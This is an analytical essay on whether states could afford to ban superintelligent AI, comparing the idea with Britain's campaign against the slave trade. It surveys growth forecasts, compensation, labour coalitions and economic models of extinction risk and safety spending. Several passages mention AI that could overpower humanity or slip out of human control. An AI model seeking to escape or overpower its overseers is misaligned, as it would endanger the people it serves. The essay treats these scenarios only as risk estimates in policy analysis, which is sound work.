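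Consumers could notice too, depending on how Congress defined superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it to include any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The term usually means AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything, but the strongest current models arguably meet the bill's definition. A ban that took away tools people already use would be much harder to sustain than one that stopped companies from building something new.

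People who think the industry is too entrenched to stop can point to all of this, and to the American slave owners. The strongest reply is that the industry is divided. No important group of West India planters paid for abolitionist campaigns, whereas Anthropic supports Public First. Hashim and colleagues report that the leaders of all the major AI companies called in September for slower development and urgent federal legislation. The industry also lacks the constitutional protection that American slavery had, so Congress could ban superintelligence with an ordinary law. It has more money at stake than the planters did but less political protection than the southern slave owners, so its position is somewhere between theirs.

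### Whether compensation could help

In 1833 the indemnity made emancipation acceptable to members of Parliament who cared more about property than about slaves. Five years later it also helped the abolitionists, who could argue that the public had paid £20 million and been cheated, because apprenticeship had turned out to be little better than slavery.

A similar payment might divide the opponents of an AI ban, but the same share of US national income would be about $1.8 trillion. That is enough to buy Anthropic at its November valuation and leave half a trillion dollars for the rest of the industry. The payment could be smaller, because companies could keep selling their existing models and would lose only the value of what they had hoped to build.

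That value would be very hard to agree on. Slaves had market prices, horrifying as that is, and officials could count them. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Its valuation was about forty times its annualized revenue, and almost all of it depended on expected future profits. Paying investors in full would mean paying them for profits that might never have arrived, and promising to do so would encourage them to invest even more before the ban began.

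Voters might hate compensating AI investors as much as abolitionists hated paying slave owners. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis 2017), a study written for campaigners against animal farming, recommends treating people in a condemned industry as unfortunate investors and blaming society as a whole. That attitude would make compensation easier to defend. Sanders and Casar take a tougher line. According to their summary, the bill would punish companies with "the corporate death penalty" and individuals with up to twenty years in prison, and it includes no payment to investors.

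In June, Sanders introduced a bill that would move money in the opposite direction, through a national wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund kept its AI shares, every American would have a stake in the industry's growth, and a later ban would reduce the value of that stake. Sharing AI's profits could therefore make them harder to give up, though it may be a good idea for other reasons.

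### Whether job losses could build a coalition

The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, think workers could give the AI safety movement the mass support it lacks. They are responding to a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to use AI accidents as warnings that rally support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a small accident is easy to dismiss as a fixable fault, a huge one might come too late, and there may be none in between. They think mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. It would also bring in trade unions, which have experience of organising across borders, and perhaps small businesses threatened by rapid automation.

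Sterri and Skjelbred's argument depends on AI replacing workers quickly. If AI replaces workers gradually, some will find new jobs, others will blame themselves for failing to learn new skills, and governments can calm the rest with small concessions. Only a sudden shock would make people in different occupations see that they had the same problem. They conclude that, in the short run, supporters of a ban might have reason to speed up automation and to oppose policies that soften its effects. They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could produce authoritarian governments instead of a ban.

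It could also come too late, since companies may build dangerous systems well before employers have reorganised work around the existing ones. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will want to see profits before they pay for each new generation of AI, so widespread automation should come before dangerous systems. But investors have just valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion in a year of enormous losses, which suggests they are willing to wait for profits.

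The indemnity to slave owners weakened resistance to emancipation, but compensating workers displaced by AI would weaken the demand for a ban. A government under pressure from unions could offer retraining, wage insurance or a basic income, all of which would let AI development continue. The Saints were difficult allies because nothing except the end of slavery would satisfy them, but most workers who lost their jobs to AI would probably settle for a secure income.

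## How much income states would give up by forgoing advanced AI

The fourth premise of the benchmark argument is that forgoing advanced AI would cost about as much as Britain's campaign did. Forecasts of what AI will add to income range from about 1 percent over ten years to growth of 30 percent a year, so the premise is roughly true under some forecasts and far from true under others. Whether it holds also depends on how much AI a state would give up.

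### What a ban would leave in place

Some supporters of restraint want to stop all further AI progress, some want to prevent only superintelligence, and some would settle for a few years' delay. Most proposals would let people keep the AI they already use. The cost of a ban is therefore the difference between what a country would earn with steadily better AI and what it would earn with today's AI.

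In practice, it is hard to give up superintelligence alone. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit anyone from training a new model with more than 10^24 calculations. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025, took about four and five times that many. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, since developers could otherwise keep improving AI without using more computing power. Existing models could keep running, and there are exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the treaty aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, a point some way short of superintelligence. A country that signed it would therefore give up most improvements in general-purpose AI, including many that would not amount to superintelligence.

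### Losing income and losing growth

The British estimate of 1.78 percent describes a lower level of income, whereas AI forecasts usually describe growth, and lost growth compounds. Suppose a country's income would grow at a yearly rate b without better AI and at b + g with it. The share of income it has forgone after t years is

1 − ((1 + b) / (1 + b + g))^t

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that world income per person grew 2.07 percent a year between 1950 and 2024, which is a reasonable value for b. If AI would add 1 percentage point of growth a year, a country that forgoes it gives up 1.0 percent of its income in the first year, 1.9 percent in the second, and about 9 percent by the tenth. The loss exceeds the British figure by the second year.

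The table gives the results for other growth rates, assuming that each one stays constant.

| Yearly growth with AI | Extra growth (points) | Income forgone in year 1 | In year 10 | Average over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13% | 0.06 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 2.19% | 0.12 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 2.75% | 0.68 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 18% |
| 3.07% | 1.00 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 25% |
| 18% | 15.93 | 13% | 77% | 89% |
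| 30% | 27.93 | 21% | 91% | 94% |

In the top row, which matches Britain, giving up 0.06 percentage points of growth a year for sixty years costs an average of about 1.78 percent of income. If the true British cost was between 0.5 and 2 percent, the equivalent is 0.02 to 0.07 points. Such differences are too small to see in economic statistics. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026) reported that in October the US government estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. A month later, according to Axios, the government raised its estimate to 4.3 percent, a revision fifteen times as large as the 0.06 points that would match the British sacrifice.

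A ban on AI might last much less than sixty years. But even over ten years, forgoing 1 percentage point of annual growth would cost an average of about 5 percent of income a year.

A short delay can be much cheaper, depending on whether AI would raise income once or raise growth permanently. Suppose AI would raise income by a total of 7 percent over ten years. If a country waited five years before starting, its income would be at most about 3 percent lower than it could have been, and it would catch up by year fifteen. The total loss would be about a third of one year's income, or half a percent a year averaged over sixty years, which is at the bottom of the British range. If AI would raise growth permanently, the country would never catch up, but it would reach each level of income only five years late. Many people might think that a fair exchange for more time to make AI safe.

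### The forecasts

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise US GDP by a total of 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years, or by 1.40 to 1.56 percent if it set off a large investment boom. O'Neill and colleagues convert the middle of these figures into 0.12 percentage points of extra growth a year (the table's second row). At that rate, a country's annual loss would not pass the British figure until year sixteen, but Acemoglu's forecast covers only ten years. If the extra growth stopped after ten years, the average loss over sixty years would be about 1.1 percent rather than 3.5 percent.

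The forecast closest to the British estimate comes from the Wharton Budget Model, an economic model at the University of Pennsylvania. It projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). If the gain grows steadily between those dates, forgoing it would cost an average of slightly over 2 percent of income a year.

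Most other mainstream forecasts are several times higher. Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption of AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. If AI raised income growth by the same amount, forgoing it would cost those countries about 4 to 12 percent of the income they would otherwise have in year ten.

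*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much higher figure, using newer experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. Like Acemoglu, it adds up the savings on individual tasks. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9 percent) by the average productivity gain (175.1 percent) and labour's share of costs (57 percent), and gets growth of about 20 percent over ten years. This is probably too high, because the method should use the share of costs that AI saves, which can't exceed 100 percent, instead of the productivity gain. A worker who becomes 2.75 times as productive needs about 64 percent less time for a task. Using 64 percent instead of 175 gives growth of about 7 percent, the same as Goldman Sachs's estimate. The calculation also assumes that automating a task is always profitable, whereas Acemoglu thought that AI could not yet do many of the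 exposed tasks reliably and that others were worth little.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Official and private forecasts for the late 2020s were mostly around 2 percent.

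The survey also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this "rapid" scenario a 14 percent chance. Even then, they expected growth of only 3.3 percent a year in the late 2020s and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, while the AI experts expected 5.3 percent in the late 2040s. Rapid progress would give the United States a GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion, based on the economists' figures. Forgoing the difference would cost 20 percent of that year's income, about eleven times the British figure.

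Economists who expected small gains even from very powerful AI most often cited delay, since electricity and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity. Others mentioned shortages of power and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, several also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

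Models at the other extreme assume that AI takes over research as well as production. Better AI then speeds up discoveries, the extra income pays for more computers, and growth accelerates. In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, automating all work over twenty years raises growth from about 2 to 18 percent a year. If growth climbs steadily to that level, as O'Neill and colleagues assume, a country that gave up advanced AI would have about a third less income by year ten than it would have had with it, and more than three-quarters less by year twenty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. At that rate, the loss would pass 1.78 percent of income within a month.

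O'Neill and colleagues think forecasts differ so much largely because AI researchers expect AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and most economists don't. But in a survey by Karger and colleagues, experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. If Karger and colleagues are right, the disagreement might continue for some years after a machine can do almost any job.

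### What the spending implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) examines how productive AI would have to become for the spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to pay off. The five companies' capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure equals 2.4 percent of US GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad and some on things like warehouses.

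For the investment to break even, the AI sector's productivity must rise by a factor of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Two more jumps of the same size would add 58 points according to their abstract, but about 40 according to their introduction. They give this highest case a 25 percent chance, a figure that rests on their assumption of a 50 percent chance of a further jump in each of two years.

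The method has the advantage that companies are backing their beliefs with money, but they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, like the rush to lay fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company may also be building for a market that only one or two can win, in which case the total would exaggerate what the companies jointly expect.

### How much of the gain a ban would take away

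Most of the low forecasts estimate gains from AI that already exists. Acemoglu's and Goldman Sachs's forecasts cover models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Businesses could keep adopting models at least that good under a ban on further progress, so states would give up very little of these gains. If Acemoglu is right that AI is worth only about 1 percent of GDP, a ban would probably cost even less than that, and certainly less than Britain paid.

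Wachter and Wachter's lowest case is similar, because it assumes that one jump in productivity has already happened and no others follow before 2030. A ban would cost the difference between that case and the higher ones. Compared with their highest case, it would cost roughly 25 to 34 percent of income by 2030.

Explosive growth depends on AI automating research, which the draft treaty is designed to prevent, so a ban would eliminate nearly all of that growth.

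The economists' survey comes closest to measuring the income states would give up, because it compares faster with slower AI progress. But the economists' ordinary forecast already includes some improvement in AI, so a ban that stopped all progress in a world heading for the rapid scenario would cost more than the 20 percent of income calculated above.

The fourth premise therefore holds if further progress would add only a few hundredths of a percentage point to growth, or if the "ban" only briefly delays a modest gain. Otherwise it fails, usually by a wide margin. This is awkward for supporters of a ban, because most of them fear superintelligence because they expect it to be immensely capable, and an AI that could overpower humanity could presumably also make an economy grow very fast. Anyone who claims that a ban would cost no more than 2 percent of income has to explain why such a dangerous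 AI would add so little to the economy. One possible answer is that the catastrophe would come before most of the gains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a ban, expects growth of about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

It is too early to judge most of the growth forecasts, but some of their assumptions are easier to check. Acemoglu treated an investment boom as a separate case, with a higher forecast of 1.40 to 1.56 percent. That boom has happened, so the higher forecast is now the fairer version.

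Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2020 the median user of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2062. By April 2026 the median was 2032. Company leaders have sometimes overestimated the speed of progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026, and later moved the date to about 2028.

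AI revenue has grown faster than expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that they had reached $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. These figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

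Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). Together, these revenues equal about 0.4 percent of US GDP. This is a poor measure of what AI adds to national income, because some customers are abroad, some of the money is spent on imported chips, and many users gain more than they pay. Anthropic also warned in its own filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, 2026).

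There is little sign of these gains in productivity so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years. This fits the economists' view that the benefits will take a long time to spread. AI could still be having a modest effect, because normal fluctuations could easily hide an extra 0.12 points a year, or even half a point. But the figures suggest that most of the income a ban would take away has yet to arrive.

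### What a country would lose at once

A ban would cause some losses immediately, because building data centres is now a large part of the economy. In the third quarter of 2026, US business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent. Columbia Business School quotes Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia, as saying, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers". The IMF (2026) makes the milder claim that US growth would have been markedly weaker without AI.

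Van Nieuwerburgh is probably exaggerating. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the year to the end of 2025, when GDP rose by 2.2 percent. Much of the equipment is also imported, and GDP excludes imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, spending on computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

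Some of the workers and materials would also go to other uses. The economist Dean Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that data centres are already taking them away from the rest of the economy. He cites widespread reports that businesses can't find construction workers, and a fall in building other than data centres since the start of 2025. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, which Rainey also blames on data centres. If data centre construction stopped, some of the workers could build houses, though probably not straight away and not always in the same places.

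Baker is more worried about the stock market. He thinks gains in share prices, driven largely by AI, are behind the recent growth in consumer spending, so a crash would hurt businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Companies have also signed contracts that assume AI will keep growing. Anthropic alone has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. If a ban kept its revenue from growing enough to pay for those contracts, its suppliers and their lenders would share the loss.

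Still, the investment is small compared with decades of lost growth. The five big companies' capital spending from 2024 to 2026 comes to about $1.36 trillion, or 4.3 percent of one year's US GDP. Even if a ban made all of it worthless, the loss averaged over sixty years would be about 0.07 percent a year, slightly less than Britain's indemnity to slave owners. Some of it would keep its value, because companies would still need computers to run existing models. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts about four years, so companies would soon have had to replace much of it anyway.

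The immediate losses from a ban will grow if governments wait. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports on a Brookings paper in whose central case AI infrastructure spending averages 3.63 percent of US GDP from 2025 to 2032, totaling $10.3 trillion. A ban in 2032 would strand far more capital than a ban today, and many more jobs would depend on AI by then.

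### Whether it is easier to give up gains that never arrived

Supporters of a ban can reply that forgoing income is less painful than losing it. Psychologists have often found that people mind losing something more than failing to gain it. British merchants in 1807 lost customers they already had, whereas nobody has yet received the income AI may bring in 2040. Even without any extra growth from AI, income per person would rise by about 23 percent in ten years at the long-run world rate. Most people would feel richer and might never think about the larger rise they had missed.

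Britain's experience gives this some support, because consumers tolerated high sugar prices for only eleven years, but hardly anyone campaigned to recover the lost exports.

But even if people mind a loss twice as much as a missed gain of the same size, that can't close a gap this large. A loss of 1.78 percent of income would then feel like a missed gain of about 3.6 percent. If AI would add 1 percentage point of growth a year, the income a country gave up by forgoing it would pass that level in year four. Doubling the whole British estimate is also too generous, because about three-quarters of it was itself forgone trade, and much of that was growth that never happened.

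Some missed gains are also easy to notice. O'Neill and colleagues accept that AI could bring medical breakthroughs that dramatically improve health. A patient with an incurable disease would notice the loss of a cure that researchers had expected within five years.

### Uncertain gains and unequal shares

The gains from AI are also very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent a year. Politicians may find it easier to give up a benefit that might never come, and supporters of a ban can point to the lowest forecast.

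The expected loss from a ban can still be large even if explosive growth is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI adds 0.12 points of growth a year and a 10 percent chance that growth goes straight to 18 percent. The most likely loss in year ten is 1.2 percent of income, but the expected loss is almost 9 percent, most of which comes from the small chance of explosive growth.

The unequal distribution of the gains is a better reason to think voters might give them up. Economists in the survey expected the richest tenth of US households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71.2 percent in 2023. Everyone else's share would fall from 28.8 to 20 percent. If wealth grows in line with GDP, and slower progress would leave the shares at their 2023 levels, the other nine-tenths of households would own about 13 percent less in 2050 with rapid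 progress than without it, even though the economy would be 25 percent larger. This calculation is rough. Inequality might rise anyway, and people care about their income and what it buys as well as their wealth.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before machines have taken over all the work, while the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year. Without redistribution, people who live on their wages would be better off forgoing that growth. A ban could therefore cost the country most of its future GDP and still leave a majority of voters no worse off.

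Researchers broadly share the worry about inequality, though they have little evidence of how large the effect will be. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 768 studies of AI's effects on people, published up to the end of 2024. Of the studies on income, 55 percent were mainly positive, while 57 percent of the studies on inequality were mainly negative. More than half of all the studies on well-being were conceptual and contained no data.

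An economy several times larger could easily compensate everyone who lost out, as opponents of a ban can point out, but voters would have to believe that the government would do it. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey favoured retraining for displaced workers more than any other policy they considered, but gave it only a 10 percent chance of becoming law.

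## What governments pay to avoid disaster, and how that changes the comparison

Forecasts of what AI will add to income mostly assume that nothing goes badly wrong. Supporters of a ban think something might, so for them the net cost of a ban is the forgone income minus the expected losses from the disaster it would prevent. Forgoing the economists' rapid scenario would cost about 20 percent of US GDP in 2050. If that scenario also carried a 20 percent chance of human extinction, expected GDP would be about the same with or without a ban, so the ban would have no net cost. Most people value their lives at more than their share of GDP, so a much smaller risk would be enough to offset the forgone income.

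A government that bans superintelligence because it fears for its citizens' lives expects them to gain from the ban, so by its own estimate it isn't making the sacrifice that Kaufmann and Pape's definition requires. Two percent of income could then be far too low a ceiling on what it would give up, since people usually pay more to protect themselves than to help strangers. Abolition may also be the wrong kind of case, and pandemics and nuclear reactors may be better guides.

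### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept for rapid growth. In his first model, AI makes people 10 percent richer every year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing six years' consumption is an expected loss of 6 percent of one year's consumption. This is smaller than the 10 percent gain, so in this model society should keep running the AI.

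It should not carry on forever, because people put a higher price on staying alive as they get richer. Let g be the growth that AI brings, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption c. Society should stop when

v(c) = g / δ

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that means stopping when a year of life is worth at least ten years' consumption, instead of six.

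How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The value of life then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33 percent. If a dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone twice as rich (a risk aversion of 2, in economists' terms), society should stop after four and a half years, at a 4 percent risk. If it is worth an eighth as much (a risk aversion of 3), society should stop after about two and a half years, at a 2 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year costs 12 percent of a year's consumption and gains only 10 percent, so society should never start in any of the three cases.

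In Jones's second model, humanity takes a single gamble at the start. If it survives, growth is 10 percent a year from then on instead of 2 percent. The largest risk worth taking is about 35 percent with logarithmic utility, 4.9 percent with a risk aversion of 2, and 1.9 percent with a risk aversion of 3. Jones's slides for a later talk, *A.I. & Economic Growth* (2025), give "2% or less" for risk aversions of both 2 and 3, which matches only the result for 3.

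Ten percent growth is a generous assumption, but the same formula works for other rates. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting. Only the third row uses Jones's own growth rate.

| Extra growth from AI (points a year) | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
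| 16 | 53% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

Supporters of a ban who also expect enormous growth can cite the two cautious columns, where raising the extra growth from 1 point to 16 raises the acceptable risk less than fourfold. Even if AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, Jones finds that the acceptable risk would reach only 7.1 percent with a risk aversion of 2, because very rich people have little use for more money. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach the same conclusion with a different model. When risk aversion is above 1, the level that corresponds to logarithmic utility, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast the growth.

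Much therefore depends on one number. Jones prefers the higher values, partly because logarithmic utility implies accepting any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview-based account of the paper, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and that poorer countries may be more willing to take risks than rich ones. He also cautions that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

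### The lives that AI might save

The case for caution weakens if AI also makes people live longer. If AI halves the death rate in Jones's model, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk of extinction rises to 57 percent with logarithmic utility, 29 percent with a risk aversion of 2, and 26.5 percent with a risk aversion of 3. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they can be compared directly with the years lost to extinction. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some danger from the technology that could cure it.

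The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pushes this argument much further. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it would then raise life expectancy unless it had more than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation, for whom refusing surgery is also dangerous.

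On this view, the net cost of a ban could be higher than the gross cost, because a ban would mean more deaths as well as lower income. Ending the slave trade made some Britons poorer, through more expensive sugar and lost exports, but nobody expected it to delay cures for disease.

Bostrom's argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly three-quarters of 1 percent of humanity. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay is worth it for people alive today as long as it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. In Bostrom's models, a delay of a few years is best in many cases where the initial risk is substantial, and never launching is best if the risk is extreme and safety work achieves nothing. He counts only people already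 alive. Counting future generations too strengthens the case for waiting, at least if waiting makes AI safer.

### What safety is worth

In the second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones starts with the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value an average American's life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). If the danger arrives some time in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be justified.

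That would be right only if money could remove the whole risk. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and they should keep adding to safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. If s is the share of income they spend on safety, the condition is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He takes the risk as 1 percent and the value of a life as 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.018, so the right amount to spend is at least 1.8 percent of GDP. This matches the British estimate only by coincidence, but it means that even someone fairly pessimistic about safety research can justify spending on the British scale on purely selfish grounds.

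Jones's full model supports higher spending. The main case assumes that half the risk is removable and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Because nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the value of life, the time available and the effectiveness of spending. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent. Giving modest weight to future generations raised the average to 18.4 percent.

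The answer is zero when even the first dollar spent on safety buys less than a dollar's worth of it. Jones tests for this by multiplying three numbers:

- the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (one half in the main case)
- the number of years available (ten)
- the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6)

The product is 3, and spending is worthwhile whenever it is above 1. The product would fall to 0.6 if safety research were one-fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. In either case, the best policy would be to spend nothing.

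A low answer to Jones's question about how much to spend on reducing AI risk is not an argument against a ban, because spending is pointless when nobody knows how to make AI safer, while not building the AI would still avoid the risk. Even in the main case, spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year leaves two-thirds of the original risk in place.

Jones's figures also suggest that a completely effective ban would be worth about 1.2 years of GDP if it removed a 1 percent risk ten years away. By that estimate, Americans would pay about as much to remove a 1 percent risk to themselves as Britain paid over sixty years to end the slave trade, on Kaufmann and Pape's figures.

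### What governments actually spend

Governments spend far less than these amounts. One percent of US GDP is about $320 billion a year. In his talk, Jones called $100 billion easy to justify and asked whether the country was massively underinvesting. The think tank IFP reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has an operating budget of $15 million and would need at least $84 million to do its assigned work. AI companies also pay for safety research, but the government's own contribution is about 0.00005 percent of GDP.

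One explanation is that people value their lives at less than $10 million when the danger is remote. The economist Joshua Gans, writing about the conference where Jones presented the paper, reports Judy Chevalier's remark that society's spending on asteroid protection implies a value of about $750,000 a life. Using that figure in Jones's main case cuts the product in his test from 3 to about 0.2, so the recommended spending falls from 15.8 percent of GDP to nothing. Gans himself thinks AI's economic value is so high that nobody is slowing it down.

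Another explanation is that the people making the decisions don't bear most of the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence. Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though each should expect to be worse off if it succeeds. Low spending in such a market doesn't mean that safety is worth little, but it does show that what a country should pay is a poor predictor of what it will pay. The strong reading of the British case depends on predicting what countries will pay.

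### Slowing down instead of stopping

A state can slow AI development instead of banning it. Models that several economists published in 2026 suggest that a slowdown could be far cheaper than a permanent ban.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building better models and researching safety. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose worked example gives a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during an eighteen-month sprint to systems better than top human experts. If the company first uses all its computing power for safety research for seven and a half months, then develops new models at the original pace while continuing the safety work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of the AI services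 they would have received over five years. Under a more cautious plan, which allows for safety research being less productive than expected, they lose 13 percent.

These are percentages of AI services, not of national income. If AI services made up a tenth of national income, losing 13 percent of them would cost 1.3 percent of income a year for five years, which is within the range for Britain. If they made up half, the cost would be 6.5 percent a year. Even under the cheaper plan, customers lose about half the value of AI services in the first two years, so a government would face complaints long before it could show any benefit.

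Spending on safety also doesn't have to delay AI progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan describes a scenario in which customers give up computing power for safety research while progress continues on schedule. Customers lose about two months' worth of services, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the initial chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

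All of this depends on safety research working. If it achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because people live with each risky system for longer. In Gan's scenario, a rule that reserved most computing power for customers and safety would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The 75 percent risk is also an assumption, and many researchers would put it far lower.

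*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a regulator that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is and can learn either by waiting or by letting companies expand it. Expansion is irreversible, so going slowly keeps open the option of stopping. The paper proves that a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives gives the best guarantee against bad outcomes. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through, which is useful for a measure that has to last. Britain's Parliament repeatedly debated withdrawing the African squadron, and a government that announced a sixty-year ban on AI could expect similar debates about ending it.

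Slowing AI development reduces risk much more if competitors slow down too. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe if both leading countries pause for two years. If only the leader pauses, it can wait only about a year before its rival overtakes it, and the chance of catastrophe is at least 29 percent.

### What countries have paid before

Models like these describe what sensible people would do. For what countries really do, the British campaign is one of several precedents.

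| Case | Yearly cost (share of income) | Foreseen? | How long it lasted | Was the danger visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British campaign against the slave trade | 0.5 to 2% | Partly | Sixty years | The victims' suffering was, the feared punishment was not |
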